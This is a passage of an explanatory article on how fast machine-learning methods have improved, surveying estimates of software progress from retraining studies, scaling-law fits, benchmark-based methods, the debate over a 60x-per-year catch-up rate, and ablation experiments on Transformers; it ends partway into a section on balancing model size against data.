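# How fast general machine-learning methods improve, and what a much simpler method would change

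## What does it mean for a learning method to improve?

Machine learning is the branch of artificial intelligence in which programs get their behaviour from data, rather than from rules written by people as older programs did. Its methods have improved quickly since about 2012, when AlexNet, a neural network for recognising images, set off the current wave of interest. Researchers disagree about how quickly they have improved, what caused the improvement, and whether something far simpler could one day replace much of what is used today and change the pace of later progress. These disputes all depend on a few measures, and some of the apparent disagreement comes from people using one word for two different quantities.

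### Rules, examples and the learning algorithm

A general learning method is a procedure that builds a capable model from data or experience, with little hand-built knowledge of the task. To build a spam filter without one, a programmer can write rules that flag messages containing certain phrases, or messages with attachments from unknown senders. Those rules encode a person's knowledge of spam, so they don't help with recognising faces. With a general learning method, the programmer instead collects a hundred thousand messages that people have already labelled, and runs a procedure that adjusts a model until its guesses agree with the labels. Much the same procedure, run on labelled photographs, produces a classifier of photographs.

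Nearly all the leading methods today train neural networks. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey by more than 100 independent experts, describes a network as layers of connected units, where a number called a weight sets the strength of each connection. During training, the network processes examples, and when it makes mistakes, an algorithm changes the weights to improve the next attempt. In an image model, the early layers learn to respond to edges and the deeper ones to things like faces, though nobody programmed them to do so.

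People still choose the architecture, which is the pattern of connections (most leading models use one called the transformer). They also choose the training objective, which defines what counts as a mistake, and the optimiser, which is the rule for changing the weights. Together these make up the core learning algorithm. A system can also improve without any change to the core algorithm, through better training data, tuning for particular chips, or tools that the finished model can use.

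### Compute, loss, benchmarks and scaling laws

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. The unit is the floating-point operation (FLOP), such as one multiplication of two numbers in the format computers use for decimals. (The EU AI Act's legal definition, on the European Commission's *Article 3* page, covers any mathematical operation on such numbers.) *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025) treats training compute as proportional to the number of parameters (weights) active at each step times the number of steps, so a model with twice as many active parameters, trained for twice as many steps, uses four times as much compute.

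Loss measures how wrong a model's predictions are. A language model has a low loss when it gives high probability to the word that comes next. A benchmark is a fixed set of test problems, usually scored in percent. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) distinguishes performance, a quantitative metric such as loss, from capabilities, the problems a model can solve in the real world. A capability may appear abruptly even though performance tends to improve continuously.

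Benchmarks have an awkward property for anyone who wants a long record: each one only covers a narrow band of difficulty. Very weak models all score near zero on a hard mathematics test and very strong ones all score near 100% on an easy test, so the differences within each group vanish. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, stitched 38 benchmarks together using 1,324 scores from 179 models. They gave every model *m* one capability number and every benchmark *b* one difficulty number, and fitted

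score(m, b) = σ(α_b × (capability_m − difficulty_b)),

where σ is an S-shaped curve from 0 to 100% and α_b sets how steeply scores rise on that benchmark. A model whose capability equals the difficulty scores 50%. Squeezing capability into one number is plainly false as a description of real models, which Ho and colleagues concede, but it does allow comparison across years.

A scaling law relates compute to results. In the classic form, which *Continued AI Scaling Requires Repeated Efficiency Doublings* (2026) restates, the loss L follows a power law in compute C:

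L = A × C^(−κ),

with A a constant and κ the scaling exponent. Suppose, purely for illustration, that κ is 0.05. Then every tenfold increase in compute cuts the loss by about 11%, and halving the loss takes about a million times more compute. Equal multiples of compute buy equal proportional reductions in loss, which is a good reason to express improvements in methods as multiples of compute too. The law is cleanest for pre-training, the long first stage in which a model processes an enormous body of text. It is less settled for post-training, the later stage in which developers refine the model with selected examples and rewards.

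### Software progress as a shift of the curve

On a graph of capability against training compute, the curve for any given method rises to the right. When researchers find a better method or better data, the same capability takes less compute, so the curve moves left. Software progress is how far the curve moves left each year. This definition follows an essay in the newsletter of Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI. Essays there give their writers' views, not necessarily the organisation's. The shift also means that a developer with a fixed compute budget gets a more capable model. Pilz and colleagues call the compute saving an access effect, since more people can afford a given level of capability, and the gain at a fixed budget a performance effect.

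Counting FLOP rather than dollars keeps changes in hardware out of the measure. Pilz and colleagues report that training an image classifier to 93% accuracy on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. Cheaper computing and better methods both lowered the cost, and the dollar figures alone don't show how much each contributed.

Many papers call the whole shift "algorithmic progress". An essay in Epoch AI's newsletter says this is probably a misnomer, because better data may account for much of the shift. It is clearer to call the total "software progress" and to keep "algorithmic progress" for the part that comes from better algorithms alone.

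One way to measure improvement in a learning method is to hold capability fixed and measure the compute needed to reach it. Most research papers do the opposite and report a higher score, but Hernandez and Brown (2020), in *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, point out that scores are hard to compare. Going from 94.99% to 99.99% accuracy is a much larger achievement than going from 89% to 94%, though each is a gain of five points. Hernandez and Brown instead judge learning methods the way computer scientists have long judged sorting algorithms, by the work needed to finish the same job.

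### Compute-equivalent gain and effective compute

The compute-equivalent gain puts a number on a single improvement. Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, calculate it in four steps:

1. Train a model in the old way with compute C and record its performance.
2. Spend the same C with the improvement added, and record the new, higher performance.
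3. Estimate the compute C′ that the old way would need to reach that higher performance.
4. Divide C′ by C.

If the old method would need five times as much compute to match the new one, the gain is 5. The third step is hard in practice because usually nobody has trained the larger old-style model, so Davidson and colleagues often settle for a lower bound. For example, Toolformer is a fairly small language model that learned to use a calculator, a search engine and a few other tools. On some tests of facts and arithmetic it beat GPT-3, which had about 20 times its training compute, so the gain on those tests is more than 20. This doesn't mean Toolformer was as good as GPT-3 in general, because a calculator helps with arithmetic while extra training compute helps with nearly everything.

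Effective compute is training compute multiplied by the compute-equivalent gain over some reference method. Suppose a model needs 10^24 FLOP today and software progress is 3× a year. After two years, the same capability needs 10^24 / 9, or about 1.1 × 10^23 FLOP. A developer who still uses 10^24 FLOP then has an effective compute of 9 × 10^24 in today's terms. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) gives a similar example in chips, where progress of about 3× a year means that a model that took 10,000 H100s in 2022 would take only about 1,000 in 2024.

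A single multiplier like this is accurate only if the old and new curves are parallel, so that the gain is the same at every compute budget. Because the gain can vary with scale, *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) writes it as a function f(C) of compute. This allows for scale-dependent innovations, whose advantage grows as training runs get larger.

Distillation doesn't fit the definition either, for a different reason. A developer trains a small model on the outputs of a large one, and the small model reaches a given level with much less compute of its own. The usual accounting leaves out the compute used for the large model. According to the essay in Epoch AI's newsletter, this moves the curve left without raising the capabilities anyone can reach at the largest budget. Multiplying that budget by a gain from distillation would therefore give an effective compute that nobody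 can use.

### Yearly factors and halving times

Some sources give progress as a yearly factor and others as the time in which the compute requirement halves. If the requirement falls by a factor g each year, then after t months it stands at g^(−t/12) of its starting value. Setting this equal to one half gives

halving time in months = 12 × ln 2 / ln g.

| Yearly factor g | Halving time | Compute after two years, starting from 10^24 FLOP |
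|---|---|---|
| 1.3× | about 32 months | 5.9 × 10^23 |
| 3× | 7.6 months | 1.1 × 10^23 |
| 10× | 3.6 months | 1.0 × 10^22 |

When the compute needed to reach a given level of performance halves, the effective compute available from a fixed budget doubles over the same period. *Algorithmic progress in computer vision* (2022) gives the simplest case, in which effective compute doubles every 12 months if each year's methods need half the compute of the year before.

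Differences in g that look small compound into large ones. Over five years, 3× a year comes to a factor of 243, while 10× a year comes to 100,000, about 400 times as much. Published estimates of g span a much wider range, from 3× to 60× a year, according to *The Closing Window* (2026).

None of this accounts for how much research effort the gains took. Economists and forecasters measure that relationship with the returns to research, r. When cumulative research effort doubles, efficiency rises by a factor of 2^r, so it doubles if r = 1 and quadruples if r = 2. For efficiency to triple in a year, cumulative effort must also triple if r = 1, but grow by only about 73% if r = 2. The same measured pace is thus compatible with quite different views about what would happen if research effort suddenly surged or stalled.

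### Catching up and breaking new ground

Catch-up progress means reaching an already achieved capability with less compute. Measuring it requires each model's release date, score and training compute. Developers do not always publish training compute, but it is observable in principle.

Frontier progress, which means reaching a capability that no earlier system had, is much harder to measure. Hernandez and Brown define effective compute by how much compute it would have taken to scale up the models of 2012 until they matched those of 2018, with more parameters, more data and some tuning, "but nothing more clever than that". Nobody did this, so researchers usually train a series of small models with the old method, fit a scaling law, and extrapolate, sometimes a very long way.

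Hernandez and Brown argue that catch-up figures probably understate total improvement. A capability first appears because some new idea has reduced the compute it needs to a feasible amount, and catch-up figures miss that reduction because there is no earlier model to compare against. Their example is DQN, a game-playing learner from 2013. Scaling it up until it played Go as well as AlphaGo did "could easily have needed 1000x or more times as much compute". The argument seems right, but it concerns the total, and the yearly rate can still be faster for catching up than for advancing the frontier. A team that is catching up knows that the goal is reachable, may know roughly how the leader got there, and can often distil from the leader's model. A catch-up rate is therefore neither a lower nor an upper bound on the frontier rate, and a forecast of new capabilities should not simply use it.

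A related question is whether changes that give a model a new ability can be measured as gains in efficiency. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, an essay revised in February 2026, treats several of the best-known advances as not really quantifiable in this way, including training on human feedback, long step-by-step reasoning before an answer, and handling images as well as text. A commenter on an earlier version, *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress*, objected that one can quantify some of these perfectly well, because a much smaller model with such training matches a larger model without it. The commenter added that training on problems with checkable answers had made things possible that were far out of reach for older models.

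Both positions have some merit, as an example from Davidson and colleagues shows. InstructGPT was a version of GPT-3 that OpenAI trained further on human demonstrations and preferences. Its compute-equivalent gain was over 3,900 at following instructions, over 130 on some other language tests, and absent on many more. One can always calculate this ratio, but when it varies this much between tests, it is hard to interpret as a saving of compute in any ordinary sense. It is probably better to record such a result as a new ability and leave it out of the efficiency trend.

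### Four meanings of "simpler"

A claim that some future method will be much simpler than today's could mean at least four things:

- The method has a shorter description. This concerns the procedure for training and not the finished model: a network can have billions of weights although the program that trains it is short enough for one person to read.
- It has fewer hand-built parts, meaning components that hold somebody's knowledge of the task or that somebody has to design and tune separately.
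- It needs less compute for the same result.
- It needs less data for the same result.

A learning method can improve on one measure while getting worse on others. In *Pre-training under infinite compute*, Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025) asked how to train a language model when text is scarce and compute is unlimited. Their best recipe makes repeated passes over the same text, limits how much the model memorises, uses larger models, and combines several of them. They estimate that, with enough compute, this recipe matches their baseline using 5.17 times less data. However, it takes far more arithmetic and a longer description.

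"Simplification" is most useful as a term for reducing the number of hand-built parts while performing at least as well as the old method. Software progress, however, measures only how much compute a method needs. A method with half the parts that needed the same compute would therefore not change measured software progress when it was published. It could affect the pace of progress only later, through what researchers built on it.

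## How fast have learning methods improved?

Researchers compared progress in algorithms and hardware in other fields before they did so for neural networks. In 2013 Grace examined several decades of results in chess, Go, physics simulation and two kinds of mathematical problem-solving. According to Hernandez and Brown's summary, better algorithms contributed roughly 50 to 100% as much as better hardware, mostly in small steps that added up to a fairly smooth curve. Grace regarded these estimates as optimistic, because problems with fast progress attract more attention and problems with good measures may progress faster. The estimates also took a lot of judgement. For chess and Go, Grace estimated how much playing strength increases when hardware doubles, and attributed the remaining improvement to software. Most later estimates for machine learning use a similar method, so if they misjudge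 the effect of compute, they also misjudge how fast methods improve.

### Retraining old and new image classifiers

Hernandez and Brown avoided most of this problem by training the models themselves. Their fixed target was AlexNet's accuracy on ImageNet. AlexNet had the right label among its top five guesses for 79.1% of images. They trained well-known later architectures from scratch and counted the operations each needed to reach the target. Reaching the target took 44 times less compute in 2019 than in 2012. They describe this as efficiency doubling every 16 months, or about 1.7× a year. Moore's law, the long-running trend of improvement in computer chips, gave 11× over the same seven years. The most efficient model, EfficientNet-b0, needed 22 times fewer passes through the training images than AlexNet and half as much arithmetic per pass.

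Even here, the answer depends on choices that look minor. AlexNet came within 0.3 points of its final accuracy after 62 of its 90 passes, and if its training had stopped there, the gain would have come out at 30×. Hernandez and Brown also smoothed the schedule that makes weight changes smaller as training goes on. This often raised the measured efficiency by 2–4×, with no meaningful difference in final accuracy. So a measurement based on real training runs can still move by a factor of two or more, and nearly all the later estimates are less direct than this one. (A widely discussed 2020 forecast of when advanced AI would arrive drew on the AlexNet result.)

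Methods for other tasks improved at different rates, several of which Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024) review in *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models*. In machine translation, a transformer from 2017 matched a system from 2014 with 61 times less compute, an improvement of roughly 4× a year. In reinforcement learning, where a program learns by trial and error, Dorner (2021) found that the experience needed for a given score halved every 5 to 18 months, depending on the task. This saves data, but may or may not save compute.

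### Fitting one equation to hundreds of models

Retraining every notable language model would be far too expensive. In *Algorithmic progress in computer vision*, Erdil and Besiroglu had instead fitted an equation to published results for image models. Ho and colleagues report that this earlier study found the compute needed for a given performance halved every 9 months, falling by a factor of about 2.5 a year.

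Ho and colleagues then applied the approach to language models from 2012 to 2023, in these steps:

1. Collect models with a known publication date, number of parameters N, amount of training text D, and loss on a standard test text. About 231 models had all of these.
2. Start from a scaling law in which loss falls as N and D grow: L = A/N^α + B/D^β. The exponents α and β say how quickly it falls.
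3. Suppose that better methods shrink both terms by a constant proportion each year. With t for years since some starting date, the equation becomes L = (A/N^α) × e^(−pt) + (B/D^β) × e^(−qt).
4. Find the values of A, B, α, β, p and q that best match the data.
5. Convert these into halving times. The data needed for a given result halves every T_D = (β/q) × ln 2 years, and the parameters needed halve every T_N = (α/p) × ln 2 years. Compute is roughly proportional to N × D, so its halving time T_C follows from 1/T_C = 1/T_N + 1/T_D.

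The central estimate for T_C was 8.4 months, with a 95% confidence interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months. This is about 2.7× per year (1.8× to 6.3×). People usually round the central figure to 3×, and it was the standard number for some time.

Ho and colleagues tried about 90 versions of the equation. Pooling the ten best gave a similar central value, 7.8 months, but a much wider interval, from 1.5 to 17.6 months. When they restricted the data to models other than transformers, the central value was 8.8 months, but the interval ran from −30.6 to 34.8 months, so the data for those models were not enough to establish that methods had improved. The central value seems fairly stable, but much of the certainty around it depends on which form of the equation is used.

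A deeper problem, which Ho and colleagues acknowledge, is that newer models use better methods and are also bigger, so it is hard to tell from the data how much each contributed to the improvement. Extrapolating Ho and colleagues' rate from 2014 to 2023 implies a total efficiency gain of 22,000×, yet no pair of models in the dataset shows even a 10,000× gain. This is partly unavoidable, because nobody trained enormous models with the methods of 2014, but it means that most of the 22,000× comes from the equation rather than from observation.

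Ho and colleagues also tested whether progress had sped up, by allowing the rate to change once at the start of a chosen year. The estimated rate was higher after the change for every year they tried, but much higher only for 2017. They do not consider this strong evidence of an acceleration, though they could easily have missed a modest one with the data they had.

### From text prediction to benchmarks and task length

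Loss on Wikipedia articles is an odd way to measure recent models, because their developers put much of their effort into post-training. Two papers from late 2025 used broader measures of capability instead. They also estimated the effect of compute differently, by comparing models that share a training recipe and differ mainly in size. Better methods can't explain why the larger models in such a comparison perform better.

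The *Rosetta Stone* paper by Ho and colleagues (2025) uses the single capability score that it derives from 38 benchmarks. It relates a model's score C to its training compute F by

C = k × ln F + b,

where k is the capability gained per unit of log compute and b stands for the quality of the model's methods and data. The calculation first finds k from the families, then works out b for every other model, and then measures how much b rises each year among the most capable models. If b rises by Δb a year, the compute needed for a fixed capability falls by a factor of e^(Δb/k).

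Only three model families had enough data, all of them versions of Meta's Llama, with four models each. The average k was 0.168 and the average Δb was 0.297, which gives e^1.77, or about 6× a year. Taken separately, the original Llama family implies 5×, Llama 2 implies 4×, and Llama 3.1 implies 20×. The estimate is sensitive to k because k is in the denominator of the exponent. A low k means that adding compute improves performance only a little, so better methods must have produced most of the observed improvement, and matching each unit of that improvement through compute alone would take a larger multiple of compute. Ho and colleagues are suspicious of the Llama 3.1 figure but had no strong reason to leave it out. Their overall range is 1× to 50× a year.

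When they instead estimated k from all models with known compute, regardless of recipe, progress came to only 2.7× a year (95% interval 1.1× to 6.5×). This is probably too low, because the models with more compute are also newer and use better methods, which makes compute look more powerful than it is. A single regression on compute and release date gave 20× (7× to 40×). Much the same records can therefore give 2.7×, 6× or 20×, depending on how the gains are divided between compute and methods.

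The evaluation organisation METR defines a model's time horizon as the length of software task, measured by how long a skilled person needs, that the model has a 50% chance of completing. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025) estimated in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* that, within the Llama 3.1 family and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 family, the time horizon grows as compute to the power of about 0.45.

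A rough version of their calculation starts with horizons doubling about every 7 months from 2019 to 2025, which is 3.3× a year. With an exponent of 0.454, that growth would require effective compute to increase about 14× a year. If actual training compute grew 4× a year, better methods and data must have supplied the remaining factor of about 3.4. Using their own data, Whitfill and colleagues estimated 3.5×, with a 95% interval from about 2× to 37×. The measure has the advantage of including gains from post-training. But the exponent is based on two model families, METR tested the Llama models less carefully than usual, and the relationship seems to flatten for the largest models.

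### Drawing lines through the cheapest models

The second method makes no assumption about how capability depends on compute, and it measures catch-up progress fairly directly:

1. Pick a capability level, such as a certain score on an index of benchmarks.
2. Find the first model that reached this level and has a known training compute.
3. Among later models at or above the level, keep each one that used less compute than any before it.
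4. Plot the logarithm of their compute against release date and fit a straight line. The slope gives the yearly fall in compute.
5. Repeat for other levels, and combine the slopes.

Ho and colleagues included a version of this in an appendix to the *Rosetta Stone* paper, using narrow bands of capability instead of single levels. Ten bands gave yearly factors from 2× to 400×, with a median of about 10×. Results varied widely even between bands that mostly overlapped. The band from 1.3 to 1.6 on their scale gave 300× a year, while the band from 1.4 to 1.7 gave 10×. Ho and colleagues considered the method less reliable than their main one because it leaves so few models to work with.

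Aaron Scher disagreed and made it the main analysis in MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025). (MIRI, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, works on the dangers of advanced AI.) He used models from 2023 to 2025, with training compute from Epoch AI's database and capability scores from Artificial Analysis's Intelligence Index, which averages several benchmarks. The median slope was 16× a year. An average of the slopes, weighted by his own judgement, was nearly 60×, which means the compute needed halves every two months. Overall, he expected 20× for the following year, with an 80% interval from 2× to 200×.

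A rate of improvement estimated from a few models released close together can be absurd. GPT-5 appeared about a month after Grok 4 and performed about as well with around a fifth of the compute. Ho and colleagues point out that, taken as a trend, this is an improvement of 5^12 a year, or about 240 million times. The gap reflects how much compute each company chose to use, not a month of progress in methods. One of Scher's levels gives about 30,000× a year for much the same reason.

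Compute estimates are often rough, and errors in them cause the same trouble. Suppose two equally good models come out three months apart, and the estimate of the older model's compute is twice the true value. That error alone would look like a 2^4, or 16×, improvement per year. The method also selects for such errors, because a model whose compute is underestimated is especially likely to count as the one that used the least compute so far. Longer periods and more models per line would help, but benchmarks rarely stay useful for long enough.

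### The estimates side by side

The yearly factors in the table are the published ones where these exist, and otherwise conversions from halving times.

| Estimate | Capability measure and period | Method | Central yearly factor | Interval or range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hernandez and Brown, 2020 | AlexNet's accuracy on images, 2012–2019 | Retraining | 1.7× | None given; 1.6× with an earlier stopping point |
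| Erdil and Besiroglu, 2022 | Image classification | Statistical model | 2.5× | Not shown here |
| Ho and colleagues, 2024 | Loss on text, 2012–2023, pre-training only | Statistical model | 2.7× | 1.8× to 6.3× (95%) |
| Whitfill and colleagues, 2025 | METR time horizon | Statistical model | 3.5× | 2× to 37× (95%) |
| Ho and colleagues, 2025, main result | Combined benchmark score | Statistical model | 6× | 1× to 50× across families |
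| Ho and colleagues, 2025, regression | Combined benchmark score | Statistical model | 20× | 7× to 40× (95%) |
| Ho and colleagues, 2025, capability bands | Combined benchmark score | Lines | 10× (median) | 2× to 400× across bands |
| MIRI, 2025 | Artificial Analysis index, 2023–2025 | Lines | 16× (median), about 60× (weighted) | 2× to 200× (80%), around an overall guess of 20× |
| Epoch AI newsletter essay, 2026 | All training, including post-training | Judgement from the literature | 10× | 2× to 50× (80%) |

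The central estimates rise over time. Progress may have accelerated, but the newer studies also differ in what they measure. They use benchmark scores where the 2024 study used loss, they capture at least part of the gain from post-training, and the lines in particular measure catching up. According to the essay in Epoch AI's newsletter, an acceleration in recent years is possible, but it is unclear how fast progress was before post-training became so important.

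The intervals aren't comparable either. Some describe statistical noise within one equation, some only the spread between a few model families, and some a person's overall uncertainty. The 2024 study's published 95% interval implies a range of 1.8× to 6.3×, but the newsletter essay gives 1.5× to 64× for the same study because it uses updated data. The central estimate is 3× in both.

### Which way the errors push

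Whitfill (2025), in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress*, raised probably the most serious objection to the statistical approach. The 2024 equation treats all developers in a given year as having equally good methods, but some have better methods than others, and developers choose how much compute and data to use partly based on how good their methods are.

If developers with better methods also train on more data, their models perform better for both reasons. Of these two factors, the equation includes only the amount of data, so it attributes the whole difference to data. It therefore overestimates the effect of scaling, attributes too little improvement to the passage of time, and so underestimates progress in methods. If developers with better methods instead use less data, perhaps because they can already lead the market without it, the equation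 underestimates the effect of scaling and overestimates progress in methods.

Whitfill considers both stories plausible and doesn't claim to know the overall sign. He simulated the effect using the real dataset sizes and publication dates from the 2024 study. With a true rate of 45% a year, the estimate was 16.5% when better methods went with more data (a correlation of 0.5) and 93% when they went with less (a correlation of −0.5). The size of the error depends on how much developers differ, which Whitfill had to assume.

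He does offer one piece of evidence that the 2024 study overstates progress. The exponent β for data is around 0.37 in controlled experiments, where the methods stay fixed, but around 0.04 in the study. The estimated rate of progress is q/β, so if the experimental value of β is correct and nothing else changes, the study's estimate is too high by a factor of about nine. This factor divides the logarithm of annual growth, so applying it to the whole trend would reduce 3× a year to about 1.13×.

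A correction that large is hard to believe. Whitfill calls it a first pass, and the two exponents could differ for many other reasons; Ho and colleagues attribute the gap to the scale of the models in their data. Hernandez and Brown's 1.7× for images involves no such equation, and direct comparisons of language models also suggest more than 1.13×. The objection still matters because even "about 3×" depends on an assumption that is plainly false. Estimating k within model families, as the two 2025 papers do, removes this bias from k, but it assumes that what holds for a few Llama or Qwen models holds for everyone's models.

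Distilled models inflate estimates of progress at the frontier because their compute figures leave out the larger models they learned from. Ho and colleagues excluded known distilled models from their main 2025 analysis. Including them, along with the Qwen 2.5 family, gave about 5× a year rather than 6×, so the choice had a fairly small effect. Developers often don't disclose distillation, however, and some distilled models probably remained in the main analysis. Scher deliberately includes distilled models, which seems right for estimating how quickly someone could catch up, since they can learn from existing models.

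The estimates are also too high if newer models are trained more heavily for particular benchmarks. Ho and colleagues tested for this by comparing nine benchmarks on which leading developers had published scores with ten on which they had not. Models scored 0.12 capability units higher on the first set, while the frontier advances by about 0.55 units a year, and the difference could easily have been due to chance. This is mildly reassuring, but the test would not detect a general shift of effort towards the kinds of problem that benchmarks contain, because that would raise scores on both sets.

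Post-training can make estimates of progress too low or too high. The 2024 study covers only pre-training, so its estimate is too low as a measure of total software progress. The newer studies count some of the gains from post-training, but their compute figures mostly leave out the compute used for it. If recent developers use more compute for post-training than earlier ones did, the figures undercount recent models' compute by more, and the measured rate of progress is too high. There isn't enough public data to correct for this. The newsletter essay found only one yearly figure for post-training alone, an informal 3× in Anthropic's safety policy, given without reasoning.

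Nearly all the estimates assume that methods improve at the same rate at every amount of compute. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* casts doubt on this. In its small-scale experiments, all the tested innovations together gave only a 7.9× efficiency gain over an older type of network. If gains depend on scale, part of the measured "yearly" progress comes from developers training larger models, and the rate would fall if they stopped scaling up.

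### The argument over 60× a year

In a detailed public reply to Scher's analysis, a critic argued that Meta's Llama 3.1 405B and xAI's Grok 3 accounted for the high figure. Many people believe that the developers of these models used a lot of compute to make up for inefficient methods. If so, other developers can easily match them with less compute, and the rate of catching up with Grok could be far higher than the rate of catching up with GPT or Claude. The critic thought that combining the two rates would give a figure that described neither.

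Scher repeated the analysis without the two models. The weighted average fell from 57× to 44×, and the median stayed at 16×. The critic conceded that the original claim was wrong but noted that removing two data points had still changed the average significantly.

They also disagreed about the spread of the results. The critic pointed to slopes ranging from about 1.2× to 19,000× a year across Scher's versions of the analysis, and far higher with Grok 4 included, as a sign that the method was unreliable. Scher agreed that nobody should trust any particular number from it, but said that the low end was still mostly above the 3× he had previously believed. He added that the main method of the *Rosetta Stone* paper hardly has more data behind it, since it estimates k from just 12 models. The critic also expected the lines to be too steep, because newer models train more for benchmarks and reasoning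 models do well partly by computing for longer when they answer. Scher replied that reasoning training is a real advance in methods, as the transformer was, but accepted that extra compute at the time of use can substitute for training compute.

Scher and the critic eventually compared forecasts. A DeepSeek model released in September 2025 had scored just under 66 on the Artificial Analysis index, with an estimated 3.8 × 10^24 FLOP of training. Scher predicted that a year later, the least training compute used by any model scoring 65 would be about 1.9 × 10^23 FLOP, or 20 times less. The critic predicted 3 × 10^23, or about 13 times less, and thought even this would somewhat overstate progress in methods. Their forecasts were much closer than one would expect from the headline figure of 60×, and the critic agreed that 3× is too low for catching up. The median of 16× seems a better summary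 of Scher's data than the weighted average, since one extreme slope can change an average a lot.

### Several-fold a year

In the essay in Epoch AI's newsletter, a contributor to some of the earlier estimates puts software progress at around 10× a year, with an 80% interval from 2× to 50×. The writer calls the evidence "pretty shoddy" and warns that the guess might change from one day to the next. The best argument for a several-fold annual rate is that quite different approaches are all consistent with it, but they are less independent than they look. Several rely on Epoch AI's compute estimates, and both 2025 statistical papers base their estimates of the effect of compute partly on the Llama 3.1 family.

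The essay includes a simple comparison between OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b and GPT-3 (2020). The two models used about the same amount of training compute, but gpt-oss-20b does far better on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam. The essay's estimate, based on how MMLU scores rise with compute among GPT models, is a gain of 2–5× a year. Benchmark-specific training or distillation could account for some of that gain, and the comparison covers only one pair of models on one exam, but it makes a rate near 1× hard to defend.

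The evidence suggests that the compute needed to reach a known benchmark score has fallen several-fold a year, but it isn't precise enough to tell whether the rate is closer to 3× or 20×. The evidence is even weaker for new capabilities at the frontier, because most of the high figures come from models that were catching up.

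## What produced the gains: a few large ideas, many small ones, or better data?

The 2024 estimate by Ho and colleagues implies that language models became about 22,000 times more efficient to train in roughly a decade. About fourteen separate improvements of 2× each could produce that gain. It could also come mostly from two or three very large ideas, or from better training text rather than better algorithms. The yearly rate would look the same in each case, but steady progress from many small ideas is much easier to extrapolate than progress from a few large ones.

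### Removing one improvement at a time

Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues ran the most direct test so far in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*. They took a small modern Transformer with 3.6 million parameters and undid one improvement at a time, a procedure called ablation. After each change, they retuned the learning rate, which sets how far the weights move at each step, and trained the altered model. They then compared how much compute each version needed to reach a loss of 5.3, the lowest that every version could reach.

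| Improvement | What it changes | Gain from this change alone |
|---|---|---|
| Normalising before each block of the network, not after | Keeps the numbers inside the network in a stable range | 1.87× |
| AdamW optimiser instead of plain gradient descent (SGD) | Adapts the step size for each weight | 1.67× |
| Rotary instead of sinusoidal position encoding | How the model represents word order | 1.44× |
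| SwiGLU instead of GeLU | The formula that units apply to their inputs | 1.17× |
| RMSNorm instead of LayerNorm | A simpler way to normalise | 1.09× |
| Newer learning-rate schedules | How the learning rate falls during training | under 1.05× |

Each of these is below 2×, and their combined gain is smaller than the table suggests. Gundlach and colleagues also built a "Retro" Transformer with four components returned to their early forms. Multiplying the separate gains predicts that the modern version would be 3.55× more efficient, but the measured difference was only 1.33×. Including the switch from the LSTM, an older type of network, raised the predicted gain to 21.7× and the measured gain to 7.9×.

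Their explanation is that the parts of a model are suited to working together. Putting a Model T engine into a modern car would probably make it worse than the original Model T, so the test would exaggerate how much better engines improved cars. Published innovations are usually measured in much the same way, one at a time in an otherwise modern system, so multiplying their measured gains together is likely to give far too large a total.

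Some changes are hard to test in tiny models, so Gundlach and colleagues took estimates from other research: about 2× for mixture-of-experts models, 3× for better datasets, and 1.6× for better tokenisers, which split text into the pieces a model processes. Multiplied by the measured 7.9×, these give about 76×, which leaves a factor of 290 unexplained.

A separate experiment also found modest gains at small scale. *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* (Josephson, 2025) describes tests on a version of GPT-2 with about 165 million parameters, in which three widely used improvements together gave a 3.5× gain. One of them, FlashAttention, speeds up training without reducing the number of operations, so the saving in FLOP was probably smaller than 3.5×.

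### From LSTMs to Transformers

An LSTM (long short-term memory network) processes a passage one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. It carries forward a memory, a fixed-length list of numbers. At each token, trained components called gates control how much of the old memory to keep, how much of the new token to add, and how much of the result to use for the current prediction. The network can use information from the start of a passage only if that information has survived every update since.

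The Transformer, which Google researchers introduced in 2017, replaces this running memory with a separate set of numbers for every token in the passage. To process a token, it calculates how relevant each earlier token is and averages their contents, weighted by relevance. This operation, called attention, makes a word 500 tokens back as directly available as the previous word. Transformers still consist of layers of weighted connections and still learn by adjusting the weights to predict text better. Researchers had also already added attention to LSTMs for translation.

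Gundlach and colleagues trained both kinds of network at a range of sizes, up to 29 million parameters for the Transformer and about 20 million for the LSTM. They first subtracted an irreducible loss of 1.9, an estimate of how unpredictable the text is even for a perfect model. The remaining loss followed a power law in compute, A × C^(−α), with these exponents:

- LSTM: α = 0.067
- Transformer in the style of 2017: α = 0.089
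- modern Transformer: α = 0.093

If a 2017-style Transformer reaches a certain loss with compute C, an LSTM would need compute proportional to C^(0.089/0.067), or about C^1.33, to match it. The compute-equivalent gain is the LSTM's compute divided by the Transformer's, so it is proportional to C^0.33. Each tenfold increase in compute therefore roughly doubles the Transformer's advantage. The improvements made to the Transformer since 2017 barely change its exponent, so the compute-equivalent gain from them is about the same at every scale.

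The experiments show this difference in slope but don't explain it. One plausible cause is the LSTM's fixed memory. Larger models trained on more text can learn subtler connections between distant words, but an LSTM has to preserve the relevant information through many updates. This is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because Gundlach and colleagues used passages of only 128 tokens. The Transformer also has an advantage that FLOP counts leave out, which is that a chip can process all the tokens of a training passage in parallel, while an LSTM has to process them one at a time. That made very large training runs practical, which may have mattered as much as the saving in operations.

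### Balancing the size of a model against its data

The other large gain came from correcting a mistake in how developers balanced model size against training data. The compute needed to train a Transformer is about 6 × N × D, where N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. With a fixed amount of compute, a developer can therefore train a larger model only by using less text.

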